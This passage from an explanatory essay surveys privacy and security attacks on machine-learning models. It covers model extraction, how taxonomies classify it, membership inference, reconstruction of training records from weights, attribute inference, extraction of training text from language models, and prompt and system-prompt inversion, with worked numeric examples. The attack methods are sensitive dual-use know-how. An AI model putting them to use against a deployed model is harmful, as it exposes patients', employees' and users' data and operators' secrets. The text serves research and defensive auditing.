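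The 2025 edition of OWASP's *AI Exchange* keeps the subjects further apart. It gives "model theft through use" its own heading and puts membership inference and model inversion under the output of sensitive data. But for threats during development, a single heading on leaks of sensitive data covers leaked data, stolen model parameters and leaked source code. The same stolen weights would therefore fall under different headings depending on whether the thief copied them from a development server or worked them out from the model's answers.

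| Source | Where it puts extraction | Main harm from extraction | Where it puts membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | privacy compromises | loss of confidential information about a model | privacy compromises |
| MITRE's ATLAS | exfiltration through an API | theft of intellectual property | exfiltration through an API |
| OWASP's *AI Exchange* | model theft | theft, or easier attacks on the model | output of sensitive data |
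| Oksuz and colleagues | privacy attacks through explanations | loss of model confidentiality | privacy attacks through explanations |

The four schemes put extraction under different headings, but the harm they describe falls mainly on the model or its owner. OWASP's older list is a partial exception because it also lists access to sensitive information inside the model as a possible effect of theft, though only after the economic losses.

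### Three criteria, applied to the hospital

One could classify a breach by whose secret leaked, who was harmed, or which safeguard would have prevented it. For the hospital's classifier, these criteria often give the same result, but not always.

| What happens | Whose secret leaks | Who suffers | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor solves for the weights and stops paying fees | the hospital's | the hospital | fewer queries, less precise scores |
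| An insurer learns that a named patient's record was in the training data | the patient's | the patient | limits on what the model retains about any one patient |
| An impostor solves for the weights, then uses them to infer a patient's diagnosis | the hospital's, then the patient's | the hospital and the patient | either kind of safeguard |
| A clinic solves for the weights, then alters its patients' data to get them priority | the hospital's | other hospital patients, who wait longer | fewer queries, checks on submitted data |

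By all three criteria, the impostor's fee-dodging is a security problem and the insurer's discovery is a privacy problem. NIST's taxonomy lists both as privacy compromises, so a hospital that relied on that heading alone might choose the wrong safeguard. For example, differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one training record, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction.

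The criteria are harder to apply when an impostor uses the weights to infer a diagnosis, because two secrets are involved, the hospital's weights and the patient's diagnosis. Keeping the weights secret might have prevented the harm, since Vassilev and colleagues note that blocking extraction also blocks later attacks that depend on it. But training a model that retained very little about each patient might have prevented it too. NIST's footnote suggests a sensible solution, which is to count two events. The hospital suffers a security breach when the weights leak, and the patient suffers a privacy violation only if somebody uses them to learn the diagnosis.

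The clinic that alters its patients' data learns nothing about the patients who wait longer as a result. Like the fraud victims, they suffer because someone has deceived a model. A rule that classed every harm to an individual as a privacy violation would still include this case, so the second criterion is useful only if it depends on the kind of harm as well as who suffers it.

It can also be hard to decide whose secret a hidden value is. MITRE's entry on intellectual-property theft covers training data because it is expensive to collect and annotate. The hospital's patient records are therefore a business asset as well as information about patients, and a thief who takes them wrongs both the hospital and the patients. The weights are also an asset the hospital paid for, but they aren't obviously information about patients. No single weight is a fact about a particular patient, although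 the whole set might reveal something about one.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend identifying three parties in every attack: the caller who sends the query, the person whose data it concerns, and the adversary. This makes such cases easier to analyse. When an impostor sends invented patients to the hospital's classifier, the caller is also the adversary, and the query concerns no real person, so only patients in the training data could lose privacy.

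The ownership criterion is practical because the hospital can apply it at once. On the day it discovers the impostor, it knows that its weights have leaked, but it may not learn for years whether anyone has used them against a patient. For the same reason, ownership is a poor guide to how serious the breach is. The hospital might need to warn patients about a leak that looks purely commercial if it can't rule out that the weights reveal something about them.

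### When outsiders have good reason to look

Some secrets are harder to defend than those discussed so far, which the operator could legitimately keep and the outsider had no right to learn. If the hospital's classifier rates uninsured patients as higher risk than otherwise identical insured ones, the patients and the public have an interest in knowing, even if the hospital would rather keep it secret.

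An auditor could find out by using the impostor's method. The auditor invents two patients who differ only in whether they have insurance, and the hospital's two-class model returns 0.30 for the insured patient and 0.49 for the uninsured one. Dividing each score by one minus itself gives odds of 0.429 and 0.961, so lacking insurance multiplies the odds of readmission by 2.24. Its natural logarithm, 0.81, is the model's weight for being uninsured. With two queries, the auditor has extracted a parameter that the hospital kept secret.

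Researchers have already used black-box access in the public interest. Gu and colleagues' timing tests led at least five providers to change their systems or documentation. The methods of Chauvin and colleagues and of Finlayson and colleagues can show that a provider has changed its model without announcing it or is serving someone else's. Each of these methods reveals information the operator hasn't disclosed.

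Developers also attack their own models to find out what they reveal. Vassilev and colleagues recommend privacy auditing, in which a developer adds easily recognised artificial records to the training data and then checks whether the finished model reveals them. Membership inference can serve the same purpose. A hospital can run the attack on its own model first, to find out how much an insurer could learn about a patient that way.

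The same explanation of a model's output can serve both legitimate and illegitimate uses. Oksuz and colleagues list auditing and recourse (showing people how to change a decision) among the purposes of explanations. But for a linear model, a single explanation that shows how strongly the score responds to each feature reveals every weight, so an operator that gives it to auditors also gives them the model. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, ten explanations of this kind were enough to train a 95% accurate copy of a small digit classifier; doing the same with labels alone took 1,000 queries.

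Operators can reply that a published finding helps everyone who reads it, including thieves. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4, and those reasons apply equally to details an auditor discovers. Operators can also point out that auditors could ask for permission and keep sensitive results private, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's models in 2024.

That arrangement worked for research into a security flaw that both sides wanted to fix. It would work less well for an audit that might embarrass the operator, because the operator could refuse permission or ask the auditor to withhold the result. Secrecy can also make an operator's claims hard to check. When OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI for part of the July campaign, it told Johnson that it would share no further information "for security reasons", so outsiders can't judge how strong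 its evidence is.

The operator usually can't tell an auditor from a thief by a single query. The number of queries is more informative, since an auditor may need only two to measure one weight, while a thief who wants to copy a model with 108 features needs 109. A limit on queries would therefore hinder theft more than this kind of audit. Withholding scores would hinder both, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that restricting what an API returns can also limit beneficial uses.

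## When do a model's parameters themselves contain people's data?

When an impostor solves for the weights of the hospital's classifier, a patient usually loses privacy only if the impostor takes a further step, such as using the weights to infer a diagnosis. But some models' parameters include training records, or numbers from which an attacker can calculate a record, so recovering the parameters is enough to disclose something about a person.

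### Models that store their training records

A medical *k*-nearest-neighbour model stores past patients' records, finds the *k* patients most similar to a new one, and predicts the most common outcome among them. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes and typically stores the training records closest to it, called support vectors. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, points out that both kinds of model contain raw training data by design. An organisation that buys one gets some of that data without attacking the model.

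An outsider who can only send queries has to solve for the stored records. Kernel logistic regression, a less common relative of the support vector machine, shows how this works. It scores a new patient **x** by measuring how similar **x** is to each stored record **x**ᵣ:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_r \alpha_r K(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}_r) + \beta$$

The kernel *K* often equals 1 when two records are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. As with ordinary logistic regression, the attacker chooses **x** and sees *p*, but the unknowns now include the stored records as well as the weights α and the bias β.

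Suppose the model stores one patient and uses only age, the bias is zero, and the attacker knows that the kernel is exp(−(*x* − *r*)²/100), where *r* is the stored patient's age. An invented 50-year-old gets a score of 0.7730 and an invented 60-year-old gets 0.8615. The log-odds are 1.225 and 1.828. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown weight, and taking logarithms leaves

$$(60-r)^2-(50-r)^2 = 100\cdot\ln\frac{1.225}{1.828} \approx -40$$

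The left side simplifies to 1,100 − 20*r*, so *r* is 57. The attacker has recovered the age of a real patient.

Tramèr and colleagues did this with 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their model stored 20 training images, so there were 1,490 unknowns, made up of 1,280 pixels, 200 weights (one for each combination of image and digit) and 10 biases. Every answer contained ten scores, so 5,000 queries gave them 50,000 equations. They started the search from random noise because they assumed the attacker would not know what the training data looked like. The published examples are recognisable copies of the stored digits. The attacker knew how many images the model stored, but guessing too high would have done no harm, because the equations still hold if the extra images have a weight of zero.

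They then attacked a model that stored all 1,257 training images, and recovered what looked like the average 3, the average 4 and so on. This doesn't establish that a record is safe among many others, because the researchers solved for only ten images, using 10,000 equations in 750 unknowns. Ten images can't reproduce 1,257, so blends may have been the best available fit. Solving for all of them would have meant finding 93,028 unknowns, which the researchers did not attempt. Anyone who stole the model file would still have had every original image.

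The two results would affect individuals differently. An average of all the sevens shows how people tend to write a seven, while a stored seven is one person's handwriting. With medical records, the stored record would describe a particular readmitted patient rather than a typical one. No commercial machine-learning service offered kernel logistic regression in 2016, so this demonstrated what could leak rather than attacking a product.

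### Parameters that summarise a few people

An average can also give an individual away if it covers few enough people. Suppose a company's model predicts salaries, and its parameter for one four-person team is the team's mean salary, 50,000. Someone who knows that three of the four earn 40,000, 45,000 and 50,000 can work out what the fourth earns:

$$4\times 50{,}000-(40{,}000+45{,}000+50{,}000)=65{,}000$$

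With a larger team, the attacker would need to know more salaries and a more precise mean. If the company rounds the mean to the nearest hundred, the mean can be off by up to 50. The deduced salary can then be off by up to 200 in a team of four, and by up to 50,000 in a team of 1,000, which would make it useless.

Retraining can let someone work out the fourth employee's salary without knowing the other three. If the fourth employee leaves and the company updates the model, the mean falls to 45,000. Anyone who has seen both versions and knows the size of the team can subtract 3 × 45,000 from 4 × 50,000 and get 65,000 again.

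A leaf in a decision tree is often a summary of this kind. Suppose its score is the share of the training patients in that leaf who needed readmission. If only one patient is in the leaf, the score is that patient's outcome. Anyone who knows that the patient was in the training data and meets the leaf's conditions can learn the outcome from the score.

Amazon's service summarized training data in another way, by sorting numbers such as age into quantile bins, which hold equal numbers of training records. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the bin edges they had recovered leak information about the distribution of the training data. For a hospital with 50,000 patients and ten bins, the lowest edge is the age below which a tenth of the patients fall, which describes the group. With ten patients and ten bins, every edge would lie between the ages of two particular people. BigML gave out the range,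 mean and standard deviation of each feature without any attack. The top of a range is always somebody's value, so the hospital would publish the age of its oldest patient however many others there were.

Many small summaries together can reveal whole records. In scikit-learn, a popular programming library, every point in a tree stores the number of training records of each class that passed through it. One tree's counts might show that exactly one readmitted patient was over 60, and another tree's counts might show that all the readmitted patients were diabetic. The readmitted patient over 60 must then have been diabetic, even if no tree tests both age and diabetes.

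Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, gave this kind of puzzle to a general-purpose solver, which searched for a data set that matched all the counts in a random forest. They trained each forest on 100 records of criminal defendants, census respondents or credit-card customers, with 15 to 22 yes-or-no attributes per record. When every tree had used every record once, the solver reconstructed all three kinds of data set without error from the forests with the deepest trees. By default, scikit-learn instead trains each tree on a random sample in which some records appear several times and others not at all. The solver then also had to infer how often each tree had used each record, and it recovered most of the data but not all.

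This attack needs the trees and their counts, which an attacker would get from the model's file, not its answers. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) extended it to forests trained with differential privacy. The added noise made the reconstructions worse, but the only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a model that always gives the same answer.

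### Solving for the one missing record

The subtraction in the salary example also works for models that predict an outcome from several features. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the trained model and every training record except one. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record with a formula.

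Let θ be the list of parameters, with the bias first, and let every record **x** begin with a 1 that multiplies the bias. The model's prediction is *g*⁻¹(**x**·θ). In linear regression, *g*⁻¹ leaves the total unchanged, and in logistic regression it turns the total into a probability. When training finishes, the pulls of all the records and of the regularisation penalty cancel out, which is the condition that Wang and Gong used to find the regularisation strength λ:

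$$\sum_i \left(g^{-1}(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\theta)-y_i\right)\mathbf{x}_i+\lambda\theta=0$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the true outcome for record *i*, and the slope of the penalty is λθ. The attacker can calculate every term except the one for the missing record. Call the sum of the known terms **v**, and its first entry *v*₁. The missing term has to cancel **v**, and since the missing record begins with a 1,

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{v}}{v_1},\qquad y=g^{-1}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\theta)+v_1$$

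In the salary example, the bias of 50,000 is the only parameter and there is no penalty. The known salaries fall short of the prediction by 10,000, 5,000 and 0, so *v*₁ is 15,000 and the missing salary is 65,000.

Now suppose that another company's model predicts a salary of 40,000 plus 5,000 for each year of service. The attacker knows everything about Ann, Ben and Cara and nothing about Dan:

| | Years of service | Salary | Prediction | Prediction minus salary |
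|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 52,000 | 50,000 | −2,000 |
| Cara | 3 | 51,000 | 55,000 | 4,000 |
| Dan | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The last column adds up to 2,000. Multiplying each of its entries by the years of service before adding gives 8,000, so Dan has worked there for 8,000 / 2,000 = 4 years. The model predicts 60,000 for him, and he earns 2,000 more than that, or 62,000. Two parameters have revealed both facts in his record. The formula fails only if the model predicts the missing person's outcome exactly, because then including that person's record does not change the parameters.

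Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the missing record. The attacker trains many copies of the target model, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one, and the second network learns to recover the stand-in from each copy. The attack worked on image classifiers even when there were 50,000 other records, and it worked from the target's logits alone. It failed when the attacker did not know the target's random initial weights. Keeping those weights secret therefore protected the missing record, even though they contain no information about anyone.

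Balle and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all but one of the training records, to find out how much data could be recovered from a trained model in the worst case. Hardly anyone knows that much about a hospital's records, and later attacks on neural networks did not rely on this assumption.

### Rebuilding training images from the weights

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images from a classifier's weights without knowing any of the other images. They relied on a theorem about ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. If training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes, the weights θ approach a state in which, up to an overall scale,

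$$\theta=\sum_i c_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Φ is the network's output, *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the image's class, and *c*ᵢ is a coefficient that is never negative. ∇ is the list of slopes for how the output for image *i* would change if each weight changed slightly. The finished weights are thus a mixture of contributions from individual training images. Only images on the margin, the ones closest to the decision boundary, have coefficients above zero. These images play the same role as the records that a support vector machine stores, except that the network's weights blend them together.

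To separate them again, the attacker starts with random images and coefficients and adjusts them until the right side of the equation matches the weights. Each weight gives one equation. A network of the size that Haim and colleagues used has about 4.1 million weights, and 500 small colour photographs contain about 1.5 million unknown numbers, so there are more equations than unknowns.

They attacked one classifier that distinguished animals from vehicles and another that distinguished odd digits from even ones, each trained on 500 images. They published the 45 best reconstructions from each, which are slightly noisy but clearly match real training images. As the theory predicts, the attack did not recover images far from the margin. Reconstruction also became harder with more training images.

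The conditions favoured the attacker. Haim and colleagues trained the networks for a million passes through the data and gave the first layer unusually small starting weights, which improved the results. They ran the search 100 times with different settings and picked the best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker who doesn't have those images would need another way to tell a good reconstruction from noise.

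Haim and colleagues also could not fully explain why the search finds real images, since other sets of images might satisfy the same equations. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) takes up this weakness and argues that the attack depends on the attacker already knowing something about what the data looks like, such as the range its pixel values fall within. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the theory behind the method as incomplete.

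An outsider with only API access would first have to recover the weights. The largest network that researchers fully copied in the extraction experiments described earlier had about 100,000 parameters, a fortieth as many as the animal classifier. Distillation would not help, because the student's weights would combine contributions from the attacker's own queries.

### Larger data sets and language models

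*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes, more ordinary training settings and 5,000 training images. In late 2025, *ImpMIA* noted that all attacks of this type were still limited to simple models and at most a few thousand training examples. It proposed using the same equations for an easier task, testing which records from a list of candidates fit them best. This is a form of membership inference, and it requires the attacker to have the candidates already.

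In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can memorise the correct labels once it has more parameters than training records, but that an attacker who wants to recover the records needs a model with many more parameters than there are numbers in the training set (the number of records times the number of features in each). They proved much of this for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. In a test with 100 photographs of frogs and trucks, they recovered all 100 from a model with ten times as many parameters as there were numbers in the data. Their method also worked on deeper networks trained on small data sets.

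The same count can be made for other models in these experiments:

| Model | Parameters | Numbers in the training data | What an attacker can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel model storing 20 digits | 1,490 | 1,280 | recognisable digits |
| Haim and colleagues' animal classifier | 4.1 million | 1.5 million | dozens of the 500 images |
| Iurada and colleagues' frog classifier | 3.1 million | 307,200 | all 100 images |
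| Tramèr and colleagues' census model | 109 | 3.7 million | no full set of records |

The entry for the census model follows from its size, because 109 numbers can't encode 3.7 million arbitrary ones. So nobody can recover everyone's record from the model, but someone might still learn something about one person, as the salary examples show.

With language models, researchers have mostly recovered the general character of the training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, 2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) and searched public web text for documents that would produce a similar change. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, training on the documents they found gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data.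 The method finds useful substitutes even when the collection it searches contains none of the real documents, so a match does not show that the model was trained on that document.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used models' weights to estimate how much of their fine-tuning data came from each source. In the best results, the estimated shares were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, two older language models. If a developer kept the mix of sources secret, the estimate exposes a business decision, but it does not expose any of the people who wrote the texts.

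*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attack that bears more directly on individuals. The attack trains the model further to reproduce a given text, on the theory that this is easier if the text was already in the training data. It detected training data more reliably than methods that leave the weights unchanged, and the paper concludes that weights contain more information about training data than earlier methods had revealed. Such an attack could indicate that a model was trained on someone's private letter. But it requires access to the weights, so it is a risk mainly for models whose weights are public or stolen.

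### How many people are behind a parameter

One way to tell whether a hidden value contains someone's data is to ask how it would change if their record had been left out of the training data. A layer's width, which the developer chooses before training, and the temperature, which the operator sets afterwards, would stay the same, so leaking either harms only the company.

Changing one person's record would change a weight, but usually by very little if the model learned it from millions of records. If the salary model's parameter were the mean of a million salaries, replacing one salary of 65,000 with 50,000 would lower it by one and a half cents. An attacker would need to know all the other salaries almost perfectly to notice the change.

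The size of the whole data set can be misleading, however, because some parameters depend on only a few of the records. Suppose the hospital's logistic regression has a feature for a rare disease, and only one patient in the training data had it. That feature is zero in every other record, so the other patients drop out of the equation for its weight, which becomes

$$w=\frac{y-p}{\lambda}$$

Here *y* is 1 if the patient needed readmission and 0 if not, and *p* is the model's predicted probability of readmission for that patient. Since *p* lies between 0 and 1, the weight is positive if the patient needed readmission and negative if not. An impostor who solves for the weights and knows who the patient is can read the outcome from the sign. This would be true even if the hospital had trained the model on a million other patients.

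## When do a model's answers expose people even if its parameters stay secret?

An outsider can also learn about people from a model's answers without recovering any of its weights. Depending on the attack, they may find out whether somebody's record was in the training data, fill in a missing field in that record, get a language model to repeat text it was trained on, or work out what another user typed.

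### Testing for one patient's record

Suppose an insurer has a woman's medical record and wants to know whether a hospital trained its classifier on it, which would show that she had been a patient there. The insurer enters her details and notes the probability the classifier gives to her actual outcome. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so in the simplest form of membership inference, the insurer infers that a record was used in training if its loss is below some threshold.

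Some records, however, have a low loss in any model. A model can easily predict that a healthy 20-year-old will not need readmission, whether or not the hospital trained it on that patient's record. Stronger attacks therefore compare a record's loss with its expected loss in models trained without it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such attack, LiRA. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to the record's losses in each group.

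Suppose the woman's record has an average loss of 1.6 (standard deviation 0.5) in the models trained without it and 0.3 (standard deviation 0.2) in the models trained with it. The hospital's classifier gives her true outcome a probability of 0.8, which is a loss of 0.22. That loss is about 100 times as likely if the hospital trained on her record as if it did not.

Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers measure an attack's success. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and held back another 25,000. The simple threshold attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time. Its overall accuracy came from recognising pictures that were not in the training data.

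Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. One attack might identify 0.1% of people with certainty and guess at random about everyone else, while another is right about each person 50.05% of the time. They have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate, such as one non-member in a thousand, and reporting what share of members the attack finds. At that rate, the simple attack found no members. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

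### One document among billions

Language models are harder to attack because many documents appear only once among the billions in their training data. Researchers also struggled for years to test the attacks fairly. Many tests compared documents from before a model's training cut-off with documents from after it, which differ in topic and style. Das and colleagues showed that classifiers with no access to the model could beat published attacks on several of these tests.

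Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which documents to train a model on. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and their order. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair by coin toss. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents swapped in. The institute's own version had trained on the same data apart from the swaps, so it showed what probability the model would have assigned to each document without training on it.

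For documents that the model saw once, this comparison ranked a member above a non-member 76.7% of the time. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it found only 3.8% of members. Someone testing 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data, would flag 38 correctly and 990 wrongly. Refinements, including a separate threshold for each source of documents, raised the share of members found to 31.4%. In the same example, that would still mean about three false alarms for every correct flag.

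A real attacker would do worse, because nobody outside the developer has such a perfect comparison model. Attackers who retrained the model from its published recipe would do almost as well, but commercial developers rarely publish their recipes. Attacks with no comparison model barely beat guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) similarly found, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, that LiRA worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but in practical settings ranked members above non-members less than 70% of the time.

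Documents are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. In the OLMo experiment, the attack began to catch most scientific papers at the 1% false-positive rate somewhere between four and eight repetitions. Pooling documents also helps. By averaging the scores of 20 documents, Banaei and colleagues could distinguish members from non-members almost perfectly, even with a retrained comparison model. Someone who wrote 20 forum posts is therefore more exposed than someone who wrote one, provided the attacker also has similar posts that the model did not train on.

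These attacks need the log-probability of every token in a document that the attacker supplies, which most commercial APIs don't return.

### Filling in a missing field

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to infer the rest. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, based partly on patients' genes. An attacker who knew a patient's dose and some demographic details could predict the patient's genetic markers.

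For example, a hypothetical model predicts a weekly dose of 50 mg, minus 0.2 mg for each year of age and minus 10 mg for each copy of a certain gene variant. The attacker knows that a patient is 50 years old and takes 30 mg a week, and tries each possible number of copies.

| Copies of the variant | Share of the population | Predicted dose | Error | Probability given the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
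| 0 | 36% | 40 mg | 10 mg | 23% |
| 1 | 48% | 30 mg | 0 mg | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 20 mg | 10 mg | 10% |

One copy fits best. The last column also accounts for how common each possibility is, and is calculated assuming that real doses vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The attacker's confidence that the patient has one copy rises from 48% to 67%.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, object that an attacker could often make the same inference without the model. Statisticians routinely fill gaps in data using patterns in similar records, a method called imputation. Anyone with a separate data set of doses and genes could learn that 50-year-olds on 30 mg usually have one copy. Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with four attacks on census data and Texas hospital records. Imputation was more accurate than three of the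 attacks and about as accurate as the fourth, which combines imputation with the model's confidence scores. They concluded that, in these settings, black-box attacks did not appear to pose a significant privacy risk beyond imputation.

One way to take the objection into account is to measure only what the model adds. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, use a formula for this:

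$$\text{advantage}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here *p*₁ is the attacker's success rate with the model and *p*₀ is the rate without it. If the attacker in the example knew only how common the variant is, *p*₀ would be 0.48 and the advantage 0.36. If the attacker could reach 67% by imputation without the model, the advantage would be zero.

One reply to Jayaraman and Evans is that imputation requires data, which the attacker may not have. If only the hospital has recorded doses and genes together, its model may be the attacker's only way to learn how they are related. The patient is then worse off because the hospital let outsiders query the model.

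That is a real harm, but it does not depend on the patient's record being in the training data. The attack would work equally well on somebody who had never visited the hospital, just as insurers can infer something about smokers from research linking smoking to cancer, even if those smokers took no part in it. To show that the model leaked a particular patient's record, the attacker would have to guess more accurately for people in the training data than for similar people outside it. Jayaraman and Evans then studied attacks that use the model's internals, because these can extract information that imputation cannot provide. Keeping the parameters secret may therefore protect patients as well as the hospital from attribute inference.

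### Getting a language model to repeat its training text

Training-data extraction gives the attacker the training text itself. In early attacks, researchers generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and used membership inference to pick out passages it had probably memorised. Nasr and colleagues later extracted gigabytes of training data from several language models and found prompts that made ChatGPT depart from its usual behaviour and reproduce more of its training text.

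In a targeted attack, the attacker has the beginning of a passage and wants the rest. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether membership inference helps. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages that appeared once in its training data. The model generated 20 continuations of each passage, and the researchers had to pick the real one.

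Choosing the model's most likely continuation gave exactly the right 50 tokens for 50.8% of passages. The best of ten more elaborate membership tests raised this to only 51.3%. Model size mattered far more, as success rose from about 20% for a model with 125 million parameters to about 71% for one with 6 billion. These rates don't apply to training data in general, because the test set consisted of passages chosen for being fairly easy to extract.

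Membership inference was more useful for checking the result. About half of the chosen continuations were wrong, and an attacker without the original can't tell which. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong continuations, the best test accepted 41% of the correct ones. The model's own probability did nearly as well, at 37%.

Al Sahili and colleagues also tested a case closer to a real privacy breach. They fine-tuned two small models on 16,500 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, including 2,000 that contained phone numbers. They gave each model the text leading up to a phone number and checked whether it produced the right digits.

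| Times the email appeared in the fine-tuning data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers recovered from Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Numbers recovered from Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |

A company that fine-tunes a model on its staff's emails could therefore expose a phone number that appears in only one email. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may already have seen some of these numbers, which would inflate the rates. The attacker also needs the text that precedes the number. A colleague who received part of the email thread might have that text, but a stranger usually would not.

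### Why extraction and membership are different risks

Liu and colleagues prove that protection against finding out whether a passage was in the training data does not guarantee protection against extracting it, or vice versa.

Membership inference depends on how much training raised a passage's probability, while extraction depends on how high the probability is now. Suppose training on a private letter raises its probability from one in a trillion to one in a million. That increase is strong evidence of membership, but an attacker would need about a million attempts to get the letter. A famous opening line may be so predictable that a model would probably produce it anyway, and training on one more copy would hardly change its probability. This distinction helps explain why the model's own probability worked so well for Al Sahili and colleagues, since that probability directly measures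 how readily the model produces a passage.

Liu and colleagues propose measuring extraction risk by the number of attempts an attacker would need. They rank all the tokens in the vocabulary by how likely the model considers them at each step, and note the rank *r* of the token that really comes next. An attacker who could choose the best sampling settings for every token would produce a given token with a probability of at most 1/*r*. For a whole passage of *l* tokens, the chance of success on one attempt is therefore at most

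$$\prod_{t=1}^{l}\frac{1}{r_t}$$

Suppose that in a ten-token passage, eight tokens rank first, one ranks second and one ranks fourth. Each attempt has at most a 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance of success, so the attacker would need about eight attempts on average, and 20 attempts would succeed up to 93% of the time. No real attacker could do quite this well, because they would have to know the rank of each missing token.

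Older methods can miss extractable text because they fix the sampling settings in advance. Liu and colleagues tested one of these methods on 900,000 overlapping passages of web text, using Llama 3.1 8B and allowing only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Even with 100,000 attempts per passage, the method classed only about 1.5% as extractable, because a passage with even one token ranked below 40th could never appear. An attacker whose API allows a wider choice of tokens would not face that limit. Liu and colleagues tested only open models, so they did not measure how much any commercial model leaks.

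Form emails and standard notices turned out to be easy to extract because they are repetitive, which makes each next word predictable. Highly unusual texts were also easy to extract, because few continuations are plausible once the model has the beginning. Removing near-duplicates from the training data to reduce memorisation may therefore make some of the remaining texts more distinctive and easier to extract.

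### Recovering another user's prompt

A model's answers can also expose its users. In language model inversion, an attacker sees a model's output and works out the prompt that produced it. This can reveal a medical question or a draft of a private letter, even if no model was ever trained on it.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reconstructed prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. To test what this could reveal about people, they inserted personal details from biographies into prompts for Llama 2 and tried to recover them. The method recovered countries 76% to 87% of the time, but first names only 3% to 6% of the time and surnames less than 2%. When a prompt asked whether a man named Andrejs Kisins liked dogs, the reconstruction mentioned dogs but called him André. An attacker would often have learned a prompt's topic but not the identity of the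 person in it.

Much of the information about the prompt is in the probabilities of words the model would almost never choose. The 1,000 most likely tokens contained 98% of the probability on average, but using only those tokens lowered a standard measure of overlap between the reconstructed prompt and the true one by 45%.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved the attack by using the probabilities at many steps of the answer instead of one, since some details of a prompt only affect later words. For the chat version of Llama 2, the share of prompts recovered exactly rose from 23% to 51% on prompts like those used to train the attack, and from 17% to 60% on requests for computer code. On conversational prompts, which are closer to what people type into a chatbot, it rose from 7% to only 13%. The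 newer Llama 3 was harder to attack, with exact recovery of 33% on the first kind of prompt and 5% on the conversational kind.

The text of an answer alone also reveals something about the prompt. Nazir and colleagues report that an earlier text-based method exactly recovered 21% of prompts of the first kind from the chat version of Llama 2. *PTP* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on reversed text so that it can predict the words that came before an answer. Its stated goal is to find a prompt that could have produced the answer, and many prompts can produce the same answer. If the answer is "Paris", the user may have asked for the capital of France or for a good place to propose.

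Evidence about a company's system prompt is much easier to collect than evidence about another user's prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that anyone can add questions to a system prompt and gather as many answers as they like. For another user's prompt, the paper assumes that the attacker sees a single answer, for example because several parties' computers share the work of running the model and the attacker controls the last one. An ordinary customer of a commercial API doesn't see other customers' answers.

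### Rebuilding faces, with or without a copy

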